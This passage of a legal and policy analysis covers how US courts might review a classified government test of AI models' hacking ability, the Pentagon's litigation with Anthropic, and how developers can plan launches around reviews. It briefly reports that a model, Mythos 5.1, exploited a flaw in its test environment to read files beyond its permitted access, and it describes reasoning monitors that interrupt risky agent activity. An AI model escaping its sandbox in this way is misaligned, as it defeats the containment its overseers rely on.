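In private review, the government gives the file to the judge, but the company's lawyers don't see it. In 2024, Congress expressly allowed this for the Chinese military companies list. A judge can check whether the file contains the reason the agency says it relied on and whether the score is above the threshold. But judges aren't hacking experts, and no one who sees the file has an incentive to point out that a task was broken.

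In an unclassified summary, the agency describes the substance of the evidence without the sensitive details. A summary for an AI developer might read, "Your model solved 104 of 200 tasks, with one attempt per task and no internet access, and the threshold is 100." The developer could then argue that a margin of four tasks may be luck, which it could not do if the summary said only "your model has advanced capabilities."

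**Cleared counsel.** A lawyer with a security clearance reads the file and argues from it but can't tell the client what it contains. This works fairly well when the evidence is a document whose meaning a lawyer can judge, but less well for a benchmark, because the lawyer would need to ask an engineer whether a result makes sense. The court would probably have to let a cleared technical expert see the file as well.

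Companies can't count on getting a summary of the classified evidence or having cleared counsel see it. In DJI's case, the appeals court left the trial judge to decide whether the company or its lawyers should have "some form of access" to the classified record. A developer in San Francisco has a small advantage because companies can generally sue a federal agency in their home district, and trial judges there must follow *Al Haramain*, which favours summaries and cleared counsel.

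### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in the most recent designation dispute between the government and an American AI developer. The dispute had nothing to do with a hacking score. The label determines whether the Pentagon and its contractors may use Anthropic's model Claude, and is separate from the Commerce Department's June directive on Fable and Mythos.

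The dispute began when the Pentagon wanted contract terms allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth made formal determinations under two procurement laws. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases.

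| | First law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Second law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocks the designation | April 8: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: against Anthropic, 2–1 |
| Position in November | Judgment for Anthropic | Exclusion upheld, request for rehearing pending |

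Judge Rita Lin explained her August ruling in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The government's whole case for the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating the contract. The memo warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted sworn statements that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model first. The government didn't dispute this and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws.

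Lin held that the lack of notice violated due process, citing the *Hesai* decision from nine days earlier. The company could easily have corrected the mistake if officials had shown it the memo. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. As evidence, she cited officials' attacks on the company's "arrogance" and "ideology", and an email Michael sent the day after the designation became final, telling Anthropic that the two sides were very close to a deal. Finally, she ruled that Anthropic didn't meet the first law's definition of a risk, which requires an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and that Hegseth had skipped required steps.

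The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. In April, it refused to suspend the designation, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

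The main dispute was whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The second law covers anyone who might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. The majority read "deny" to include declining to allow something, so openly insisting on contract restrictions could count. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was targeting deliberate and deceptive subversion. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) agrees with her and warns that ordinary licence terms could now put a contractor at risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, but its concern follows fairly directly from the majority's definition.

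The two courts could both be right about the statutes, since only the first law requires an "adversary". Their constitutional conclusions are harder to reconcile because both cases arose from the same events. Lin found violations of the First and Fifth Amendments, while the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits.

Notice is still in dispute. The second law normally requires officials to warn a company and let it respond, with an exception for urgent cases. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received a notice on March 4 but didn't get the determination until March 19. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that the company petitioned the full D.C. Circuit on October 13, arguing that Hegseth had skipped the steps Congress required and that the ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

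In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. This prediction seems a bit too confident, since three cases are not many and full-court rehearings are rare. The case was still open in mid-November.

Neither ruling shows how a court would treat a secret score. The government filed its entire record in the San Francisco case publicly, and Anthropic won the due process argument largely by showing that the memo was technically wrong. If the memo had been classified, Anthropic might never have learned which errors to correct.

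### A developer that thinks its score is wrong

Suppose the NSA tells a San Francisco developer that its new model is covered, but doesn't give the model's score. The developer suspects a mistake because its own tests put the model well below Mythos Preview.

Under section 5(c), the developer couldn't sue solely because the NSA director skipped the consultation with the director of CISA that the June order requires. It would have to sue under the APA and the Fifth Amendment. In *Ralls*, the D.C. Circuit heard a due process claim even though a statute expressly barred courts from reviewing the president's decision. Section 5(c) is a standard clause in an executive order, which is a weaker obstacle to review than the statute in *Ralls*.

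A bigger problem for the APA claim is that courts review only "final agency action", which under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) means that the agency has finished deciding and that the decision has legal consequences. The NSA director's decision would meet the first condition but probably not the second, since a covered model's developer has no new legal duties.

The developer's best precedent on this point may be *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016). The Corps had determined that land owned by peat-mining companies contained protected waters. The Supreme Court allowed the companies to sue because the opposite finding would have protected them from some government lawsuits for five years. A covered designation would have a similar consequence if officials promised not to restrict models that fell below the threshold, but no such promise is public.

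Judge Lin also took a practical view of finality when she reviewed Hegseth's social media post. But his post ordered contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic, whereas the June order only invites developers to cooperate.

The government could also argue that the courts have no standard to apply. The Federal Register text specifies whom the NSA director is to consult but not how to choose the threshold. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a fired CIA employee couldn't get APA review because the statute left dismissals to the CIA director's judgment, but that he could bring constitutional claims. A developer might likewise be left with only its due process claim, which requires a protected liberty or property interest.

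If the Commerce Department restricted the model because of its score, the restriction would affect a protected interest of the developer and have a clear legal consequence. But the developer could not challenge it under the APA, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from APA review. The developer would have to argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

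Even if the developer gets past these obstacles, a judge would almost certainly defer to the NSA on how much hacking ability is dangerous and where to set the threshold. The developer would do better to argue that the NSA made a factual mistake or broke its own testing rules, and it could support some of these arguments without seeing the test.

| Possible mistake | What the developer could submit | What the judge would check in private |
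|---|---|---|
| The NSA tested the wrong version | Delivery records and the version's digital fingerprint | The version in the test logs |
| The model had a lucky run | Its scores on public tests, with margins of error | The number of tasks and the margin over the threshold |
| The NSA gave it better tools than other models | A statement of the tools it comes with | The settings for each model |
| Some tasks were faulty or had leaked | A search of its training data for known flaws | The tasks, with help from a cleared expert |
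| The NSA treated a rival more leniently | Public scores for both models | The rival's result |

The first mistake would be the easiest to prove, and the fourth the hardest. The developer could also ask the judge to compare the NSA's ranking of well-known models with public rankings. If the NSA ranked the developer's model above Mythos Preview, but the model ranked far below it on every public test, the NSA would need to explain the difference. Public tests sometimes rank the same models differently, though, so a modest difference would prove little.

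DJI's case would help with the last row only if the NSA had tested the rival. DJI complained that the Pentagon hadn't listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, and the court replied that an agency needn't investigate every similar company before listing one. But an agency that has considered two similar cases and decided them differently must explain why. The NSA probably has results for several leading models, which would give an AI developer a stronger argument about unequal treatment than DJI had.

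Even a successful lawsuit would probably come too late for the model in question. Hesai waited more than two years for its ruling, and the D.C. Circuit took six and a half months to decide Anthropic's case on an accelerated schedule. A court could well leave the designation in place while the NSA writes a better explanation. The main benefit of winning would be a fairer procedure for the developer's next model. In both August decisions, the D.C. Circuit held that a newer listing didn't make the challenge to an older one moot, partly because the Pentagon might repeat the same violation. A developer could make the same argument after replacing the disputed model.

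### Whether a barrier to release is a prior restraint

A developer could also make a free speech argument that doesn't depend on the score. A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before publication, and courts almost never allow one. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it held that a state film censor had to decide quickly, go to court to block a film and carry the burden of proof there. A mandatory AI review with a secret standard and no deadline would fail those requirements.

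The argument works only if releasing a model is speech. Courts have accepted that computer code can be speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that export licensing for encryption code was a prior restraint on a mathematician who wanted to publish his program, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

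The main reply is that the government would regulate what a model does, not what its developer wants to say. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld a ban on posting it online because the ban targeted the program's function. Developers' speech argument is even weaker for model weights, which are billions of numbers that no person wrote and nobody can read as an argument, and a threshold for hacking ability clearly targets function.

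This reply is strong for a closed model, which customers use as a service. It is weaker for an open model, because publishing weights resembles publishing research, and other scientists learn from the weights. But the framework reportedly excludes open models, so the developers with the best free speech argument have little need to make it. The reply is also weaker for a ban on every use of a model, since most of what people ask a chatbot to write has nothing to do with hacking.

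For now, the government can also answer that a voluntary review doesn't restrain anyone. Under *Bantam Books*, a court could examine whether the review is voluntary in practice, but the developer would need evidence of informal pressure.

Retaliation may be the more practical free speech claim, since it worked for Anthropic in San Francisco and doesn't require a court to decide whether model weights are speech. A developer would have to show that officials designated its model, or restricted it afterwards, largely because of the developer's public criticism. The government could then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same without the criticism. It could easily cite a high score on a classified test as proof, and the developer could not question that score unless the judge examined the file or gave a cleared lawyer access.

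## What developers can plan around

A court case would probably outlast the disputed model's commercial life, so most developers would gain more by planning for a designation than by fighting one. The order specifies a few of the things they need to know. They can guess at others from press reports and from what happened to earlier models, and they have to leave slack in their schedules for the rest.

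| Planning fact | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The government has a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Firm | The order |
| The designation depends on hacking ability | Firm in the order, less so in practice | Sources say the framework refers to national security risks in general |
| A developer can ask whether its model is covered | Firm | The order |
| Only closed models near the frontier are covered | Likely | Unnamed sources in two newsrooms |
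| Officials prefer a version close to release | Likely | Unnamed sources |
| The threshold | Unknown | |
| How long a determination takes | Unknown | |
| What ends a review | Unknown | |

Even the firm terms have gaps. A developer can ask for a determination but can't make officials answer, and the 30 days don't limit how long partners have the model before the public does. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a client memo from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues expect a narrow release to partners after the access period, not an immediate public launch. A sensible schedule allows time to wait for a determination and for a partner-only release before the public launch.

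The order doesn't provide for a verdict, so the review could end when the 30 days run out, when an official approves the launch, or when the developer has fixed whatever the testers found. The June cases suggest that it ends with approval. OpenAI waited for clearance before launching GPT-5.6 broadly, which the Center for American Progress sees as formalizing government approval of public releases. But both cases came before the framework, which may have a clearer rule.

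A developer also can't tell when a reviewed model needs another review. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Twenty-six days later, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's system card, its public safety report, about "dots", a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra. The model was the same, but an always-on agent with more tools might score higher on a hacking test.

### The releases of September to November 2026

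The leading companies released several models after the White House briefed them on the framework on August 4. These releases are the best available guide to how the framework affects a launch, although the companies and the government have published very little about the reviews.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. As with version 5, the two share a model, and only vetted users get Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes attempts by three private organizations, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan, to break Fable's cyber safeguards. The government may still have tested the model. In June, Anthropic had promised officials earlier access, and a company might leave a classified test out of a public report.

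Only 28 days passed between the briefing and the release, so Fable 5.1 can't have gone through a full 30-day review that began after the briefing. Either the review was shorter or began earlier, or there was no review.

Astra is a more useful case because its developer, OpenAI, considers it exceptionally good at hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. In August, OpenAI had written that it "will work with relevant government agencies" to test the model. If the testing began after that statement and ended before the launch, it took at most 33 days.

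*OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited Astra to businesses. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that only a limited group of testers would be able to use its full power. Microsoft offered Astra to some of its cloud customers on the first day, according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (Sweetman and Moneypenny, 2026). Microsoft updated that page a day later, and the page's web address contains the words "now generally available", so access probably widened quickly. It isn't clear whether officials asked for any of these limits or OpenAI chose them itself.

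A company's own caution can matter more than the government's. In late September, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". A developer that allows 30 days for officials but no time for its own safety tests has probably overlooked the larger risk to its release schedule.

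Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). That was 69 days after the previous version, so a full review would have taken more than 40% of the time between the two releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. No public account seems to give a start date, end date or result for a government review of any of these models.

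The autumn's events are still mildly reassuring for developers. Astra, the model most likely to have been covered, reached paying customers 34 days after the date on the framework. There are no reports of the government ordering any of these models off the market. But outsiders learn of a review only when a company mentions it or a launch goes wrong, so nobody can calculate a typical review length from these cases.

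### Estimating the odds of designation

A developer can estimate its chance of designation by comparing its model with the ones officials restricted in June. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that Washington approved the partners under the June order. If so, officials were already treating GPT-5.6 as a covered model, or something close to it. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) linked that launch to the limited return of Mythos 5 on the same day and described both as part of government vetting for cybersecurity risks. A closed model that hacks as well as GPT-5.6 or Mythos 5 is therefore a strong candidate for designation.

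Officials had other reasons to act in June, which weakens this comparison. The directive against Anthropic followed a report of a jailbreak, and neither company has disclosed a score on the classified test.

The leading developers have their own public cyber thresholds, which determine what safeguards a model needs, but these thresholds measure different things.

- **OpenAI.** OpenAI rates a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.
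- **Anthropic.** A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with attacks that use known methods, but large operations still need people. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself, develops new offensive capabilities and adapts to stay inside a network.
- **Google DeepMind.** The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has a level for models that help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

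The top company thresholds are almost certainly too high to serve as a proxy for the government's. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, so GPT-5.6 hadn't reached it when officials asked for a limited launch. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, although it hacks at least as well as Mythos 5, which the government restricted in June. A developer whose model reaches Critical or Tier 2 should therefore expect a designation, but one whose model falls short has little basis for ruling one out. Tier 1 is too low to serve as a proxy, because many models can help someone carry out a known attack.

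OpenAI's lower level, High, is probably closer. The 2025 version of its framework applies that level to models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Google's level is the hardest to use because it depends on how much extra damage attackers would do, rather than directly on what the model can do.

**Scores on open tests.** A developer can run public benchmarks on its own model and compare the results with those of known models, but it doesn't know which skill the NSA measures. In Anthropic's results on a test built from open-source software, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 each found flaws in 79% to 80% of trials. But Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. A model like Opus 5 would therefore score close to the leaders if the NSA tests how well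 models find flaws, but far behind them if it tests how well they exploit those flaws.

Some tests are also too easy to separate the best models. Given 50 groups of known crashes in an old version of Firefox, Mythos 5.1 built working exploits in 245 of 250 trials. ExploitGym, a public benchmark from Berkeley and several partners, leaves more room for higher scores and is much larger, with 869 real flaws in open-source programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. If the tasks are independent, the standard error on a score near 50% is about 1.7 percentage points. At two hours per task, a full run could take 1,738 hours, though a developer can run many tasks at once.

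A developer should test its model without safeguards, as CAISI does and the NSA probably does. On most of Anthropic's products, when Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a hacking request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so Fable's hacking ability measured with safeguards on is nearly the same as Opus 4.8's. Without safeguards, the same underlying model captured an average of 11.8 of the 16 flags on ExploitBench, or about 74%. When Anthropic's testers automatically prompted the model to keep trying after it stopped early, the average rose to 12.6 flags, a gain of 5 percentage points.

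**From evidence to a probability.** Suppose a developer's closed model scores about 50% on ExploitBench. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. The developer doesn't know the threshold, so it assigns a weight to each of several possible thresholds. The weights and chances below are assumptions.

| Where the threshold might be | Weight | Chance the model is covered | Contribution |
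|---|---|---|---|
| Near GPT-5.5 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Near Mythos Preview | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Near Mythos 5.1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | | | **40%** |

The 20% in the second row allows for chance error and for differences between ExploitBench and the secret test. Another developer could reasonably choose weights that gave 25% or 60%. The method is still useful because it shows what the estimate depends on. It would help this developer most to know whether officials consider a model like GPT-5.5 covered.

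### A worked example of the costs

The developer can now compare the cost of asking officials with the cost of staying silent. All the figures are assumptions except the length of the suspension, which comes from the June controls.

- The chance that the model is covered is 40%.
- Each day of delay before launch costs $2 million.
- A forced suspension after launch costs $10 million a day for 18 days, or $180 million. The daily cost is higher because customers already depend on the model.

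A developer can ask whether a model is covered once the model is ready. If it is covered, the launch is delayed by 30 days, which costs $60 million; otherwise, the launch goes ahead. With a 40% chance that the model is covered, the expected cost is 0.4 × $60 million = $24 million.

If the developer asks for a review early, it spends $5 million to prepare and submit an unfinished version of the model. Most of the review then happens before the planned launch date, so a designation delays the launch by only 10 days, which costs $20 million. With a 40% chance of designation, the expected cost is $5 million + 0.4 × $20 million = $13 million.

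A developer that doesn't ask launches on time. If the model is covered, the government intervenes with probability r. The expected cost is 0.4 × r × $180 million = $72 million × r.

If r is the chance that the government would intervene, not asking has an expected cost of $72 million × r. That is less than the $24 million cost of asking at launch if r is below one third, and less than the cost of asking early if r is below 13/72, or about 0.18. Asking early is therefore the cheapest option for a developer that can do it, unless the developer thinks the government would intervene in fewer than about 18% of such cases.

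Nobody has good evidence about r, because no developer is publicly known to have released a covered model without asking. Asking doesn't remove the risk, either. Anthropic worked with government testers before it launched Fable 5, and the Commerce Department still forced the model offline. If a reviewed model has a chance s of a later suspension, the expected cost of asking rises by $72 million × s, and the break-even values apply to r − s. A developer that thinks officials would intervene in 30% of cases without a review (r) and 15% of cases with one (s) would do slightly better not to ask, even if it could ask early.

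The conclusions also change with the other assumptions, as the table shows. Its last two columns give the value of r below which not asking is cheaper.

| Assumptions | Cost of asking when ready | Cost of asking early | Break-even r, asking when ready | Break-even r, asking early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $24m | $13m | 33% | 18% |
| Officials take 5 days to answer | $34m | $13m | 47% | 18% |
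| Partners get the model 12 days before the public | $33.6m | $22.6m | 47% | 31% |
| A suspension lasts 60 days | $24m | $13m | 10% | 5% |
| The chance of being covered is 10% | $6m | $7m | 33% | 39% |

A slow answer delays only a developer that waits until launch to ask, because one that asks early can do other necessary work in the meantime. The 12-day partner phase is the time GPT-5.6 spent in limited release, and the example assumes that the developer earns nothing from partners during it. The last row shows that if the chance of being covered is below 12.5%, the $5 million spent on early preparation is more than the expected cost of the delay it would avoid.

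A public threshold would help the developer decide whether to spend the $5 million on an early review. If its own tests reliably showed whether the model was covered, it would pay for the review only when needed. The expected cost would then be 0.4 × ($5 million + $20 million) = $10 million instead of $13 million. Publishing the threshold without the tasks would save less, because the developer would still have to guess the model's score.

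The early option may not exist, however, because officials prefer models close to release, according to Axios. If they insist on a finished model, the developer has to pay the $24 million or stay away and accept the risk. The break-even value of r would then return to one third, making staying away more attractive.

A compromise on timing might be possible. In the example, the early option starts the 30-day period only 20 days before the planned launch. Officials might accept a version that is three weeks from release, especially if the developer promises to report any later change that improves its hacking ability. Early submission saves $11 million and a public threshold saves another $3 million, so the developer would benefit more from an agreement on timing than from learning the threshold.

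### Contracts and customer commitments

Law firms began advising developers on these questions within days of the order. Their memos, written before the framework existed, show what lawyers were telling clients to prepare for, not what officials require. Levi and colleagues recommend that developers assess their models' hacking ability internally, plan for the 30 days, and decide which staff will handle classified evaluations and need clearances. They warn that a company that stays out could be at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts or becoming a trusted partner. Cooper and colleagues, at Jenner & Block, add that such a company could face criticism if its model later harmed national security.

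Jenner & Block's most concrete advice is that developers should insist on legal and technical protection for their information before they hand over a model. The order leaves the details to the framework. A developer would want a written agreement on who may use the model, whether and for how long the government may keep a copy, and whether it can share results with other agencies. The agreement should also record the delivery date, because otherwise the two sides could disagree about when the 30 days began.

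In its memo, Skadden advises those waiting for new models to prepare for delays. A developer can reduce the damage from delays by promising customers a level of service instead of a particular model on a particular date. For example, a contract with a bank could require the developer to deliver the new model within 60 days of the end of any government review, and to let the bank use the previous model at a lower price until then.

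The contract should cover suspensions after launch as well as delays before it. A developer that verifies customers' nationality in advance could keep serving Americans under an order like the one in June, although the checks would cost money and deter some users. The developer also needs an older model ready as a replacement, and customers should test their products on it beforehand.

### Hosting, staff and outside testers

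It isn't clear who would run the high-security environment that the framework reportedly requires. If the developer ran it, the test could conflict with the developer's own safety measures. OpenAI wrote in August that it monitors Astra's work as an agent everywhere, including in evaluations. The monitors read the model's reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts risky activity, which would make up almost all of a classified hacking test. Monitors left on during the test could read the secret tasks and lower the model's score by stopping it halfway through, but turning them off would let a powerful hacking model run without its usual supervision. The developer and the government need to settle this before the test starts, perhaps by having cleared staff run the monitors inside the government's environment.

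Containment is also a practical concern. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its test environment and read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but the same behaviour would be more serious on a computer that held classified material.

If the reported limits on employees' access apply to the developer's staff, they would interrupt capability assessment as well as ordinary work. Anthropic, for example, bases its judgment that Mythos 5.1 can't replace its senior researchers mainly on its employees' extensive daily use of the model. A developer that relies on this kind of evidence should collect it before the review and ask for an exception for the engineers who fix safety problems.

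Testing by foreign governments is another scheduling problem. In October, Conner listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with them. Until officials answer this, a developer that wants the UK's AISI to test its model should arrange the testing before the US review starts or get written permission to do both at once.

### What to tell investors

A developer that sells shares must not mislead investors, whether or not its stock trades publicly. Silence is usually safer than a partial statement. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission alone doesn't violate the main ban on misleading statements to investors, but a half-truth can. A developer that promises a December launch while knowing that officials have just begun a 30-day review therefore takes more legal risk than one that says nothing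 about the launch.

Risk warnings have the same problem. Before any designation, a company can accurately write that the government might review or restrict its models. Once its main product has been designated, the same wording could mislead investors by presenting this as only a possibility. The company would do better to state that its models may be subject to government review at any time, that a review can delay a launch, and that it may be unable to disclose a review.

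A developer can tell investors the expected financial effect of a delay or suspension without publishing its classified score, which the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules bar from company filings. A company with the costs in the worked example could say that a 30-day delay would cost about $60 million and an 18-day suspension about $180 million, without revealing whether any model is covered.

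## Ways to keep a test secret and the rule knowable

Developers have to guess at so much because officials have withheld both the rule and the test. Other regulators have separated the two. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes the kinds of attack a power plant must survive but not how many attackers to expect. The Department of Homeland Security used to publish the chemical quantities that brought a site into its anti-terrorism programme, but not how it ranked the sites. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept the equations behind its bank stress tests secret until 2025. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has no secret test.

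| Regime | Public | Withheld | Who may see the withheld part | How a party can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Kinds of attack to defend against | Number of attackers, their weapons, size of bombs | People who pass a background check and need the details | Comment on the rule, ask for a hearing on an order, sue |
| US chemical sites, 2007–2023 | Chemicals and quantities that trigger a report | Most of the method for ranking sites by risk | Officials and contractors (each site learned its own tier) | Ask for a new decision after changing operations, contest an order |
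| US bank stress tests | Models, draft scenarios, each bank's results | Final scenarios, until bank portfolios are fixed | Federal Reserve staff | Comment every year, ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider |
| EU AI Act | Compute presumption, other criteria, list of models | Companies' trade secrets | EU officials | Argue when notifying, ask for reassessment, sue |

### Nuclear plants and chemical sites

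The NRC's rule, 10 CFR 73.1, describes a "design basis threat", the attack that a plant's guards and barriers must be able to defeat. The public text covers assaults by well-trained attackers who are willing to die, help from an insider, vehicle bombs on land or water, and cyberattacks. The numbers are in separate guidance, which for power plants is Safeguards Information, a category Congress created for security details that are sensitive but unclassified. An employee who needs the details can read them without a security clearance, after a background check that includes fingerprints and an FBI records search.

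A similar category for AI would solve the problem of the head of security who knows the threshold but can't tell her engineers. The NSA could give the threshold to the people who train the models, after a check much quicker than a clearance. Congress would probably have to pass a law first, because an agency can't exempt a record from FOIA just by calling it sensitive. The arrangement also suits nuclear plants better than AI labs. Plant operators are few and already hold licences, while a new AI developer may have no relationship with the government.

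The public half of the nuclear rule also gives outsiders something to contest. When the NRC revised the rule in 2007, it left out attacks from the air. Public Citizen and a California group sued over the omission, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the rule in 2009. The groups could argue about what plants should have to withstand without knowing any of the secret numbers, whereas critics of the AI framework have to rely on leaks.

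The chemical programme shows what can go wrong when the decisive step is hidden. Its regulations listed more than 300 chemicals with a quantity for each. A site holding 2,500 pounds of chlorine, for example, had to fill in an online questionnaire. Officials then decided whether the site was high-risk and, if so, put it in one of four tiers. More than 40,000 sites reported, but only about 3,200 were in the high-risk group when Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023. The listed quantities were a public floor, so a site below them normally had nothing to do, although officials could still ask it for information.

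In 2011 the department disclosed that a mistake in its risk model had affected the tiers of several hundred sites. A site couldn't have found the mistake from its own tier. A site that had changed its operations could ask for a new decision, and officials had 45 days to answer. The regulations had no equally clear route for a site that had changed nothing but thought officials had ranked it wrongly. An AI developer that doubts its score is in the same position.

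### The Federal Reserve's change of course

In a stress test, the Federal Reserve estimates how much capital a large bank would lose in a severe recession. If a bank starts with capital equal to 12% of its risk-weighted assets and the models project a low of 9%, the extra capital it must hold includes that three-point drop and four quarters of planned dividends. So a bank's legal requirement depends on a government test, as an AI model's covered designation does.

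In the Federal Reserve's bank stress test, a scenario sets the path of 28 variables, such as unemployment and house prices, and 21 models use it to estimate each bank's losses. Before 2025, the Federal Reserve published each year's scenario and a general description of the models, but not the full equations. It feared that banks would use the equations to move money into assets with low projected losses, which would improve their results without making them safer.

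The Federal Reserve announced in December 2024 that it would disclose its stress-test models. Banking groups sued the same month. *Federal Court Extends Stay in Lawsuit Challenging Stress Testing*, a legal news summary, lists the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce among the plaintiffs, who argued that the secretive process violated the Administrative Procedure Act. *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn* describes a court filing of May 23, 2025, in which the two sides paused the case and the Federal Reserve committed to a September 30 deadline. ABA Banking Journal's *Court grants extension of pause in stress test lawsuit* (2025) reports that the court extended the pause at the end of July. The banks therefore got the models without a ruling that they were legally entitled to see them. The lawsuit probably sped up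 the disclosure, but the Federal Reserve had promised it before the banks sued.

The Federal Reserve published its proposed rule, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), with the models' equations, variables and coefficients, and the reasons for choosing them over alternatives. Under the proposal, the Fed would publish the models by May 15 each year and take public comment before any "material" change, meaning one that could move a single bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or banks' ratios by at least 0.1 points on average.

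The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the changes on September 30, 2026. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the vote was 6–1, and *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) reports that the final rules largely follow the proposal. From 2028, a bank that takes the test every year will have its buffer based on the average of its last two results. Until then, the old buffers mostly stay in place. *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* explains that the Federal Reserve froze them through 2027 to calculate new ones with models that reflect public comments.

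The Federal Reserve still keeps the final scenario secret until the banks' portfolios are fixed. Under the proposal, the test uses each bank's balance sheet from September 30, and the Fed releases the draft scenario by October 15, too late for a bank to rearrange the portfolio being tested.

The NSA could similarly require a developer to submit a fixed version of its model, identified by a digital fingerprint, before telling the developer the token budget, the tools and the cut-off. The developer couldn't then tune that version to the test. It could still tune the next one, so the agency would have to vary the settings and replace the tasks, much as the Federal Reserve writes a new scenario each year. Tasks that contain unpatched flaws would have to stay secret even after the developer submitted the model.

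Making the models public has drawbacks. In a 2025 memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, Federal Reserve staff members Aiken, Williams and colleagues warned of a "model monoculture", in which banks copy the official models and so miss the same risks. They also warned that consultation could delay changes while risks build up in areas the test treats mildly. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the reform, said it would significantly weaken the test, 鲍 reported. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official at the advocacy group Better Markets, calls the test "increasingly hollow" and wants it to stop being used to set capital requirements.

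The delay would be worse for a hacking test. An agency that had to take comments before every important change could easily end up using a benchmark that all the leading models had already mastered. It could instead make the change immediately and tell developers afterwards how much the scores of a few well-known models had moved. A notice that the new version lowers most scores by about four points would let developers know that their old results were out of date without revealing any tasks.

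The banks' legal argument would also be harder for an AI developer to use, because the Federal Reserve's models were not classified.

### The EU's designation procedure

Under the AI Act, developers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" must test for serious risks, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model from theft. Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model passes the Act's compute threshold of 10^25 operations, or after the developer learns that it will.

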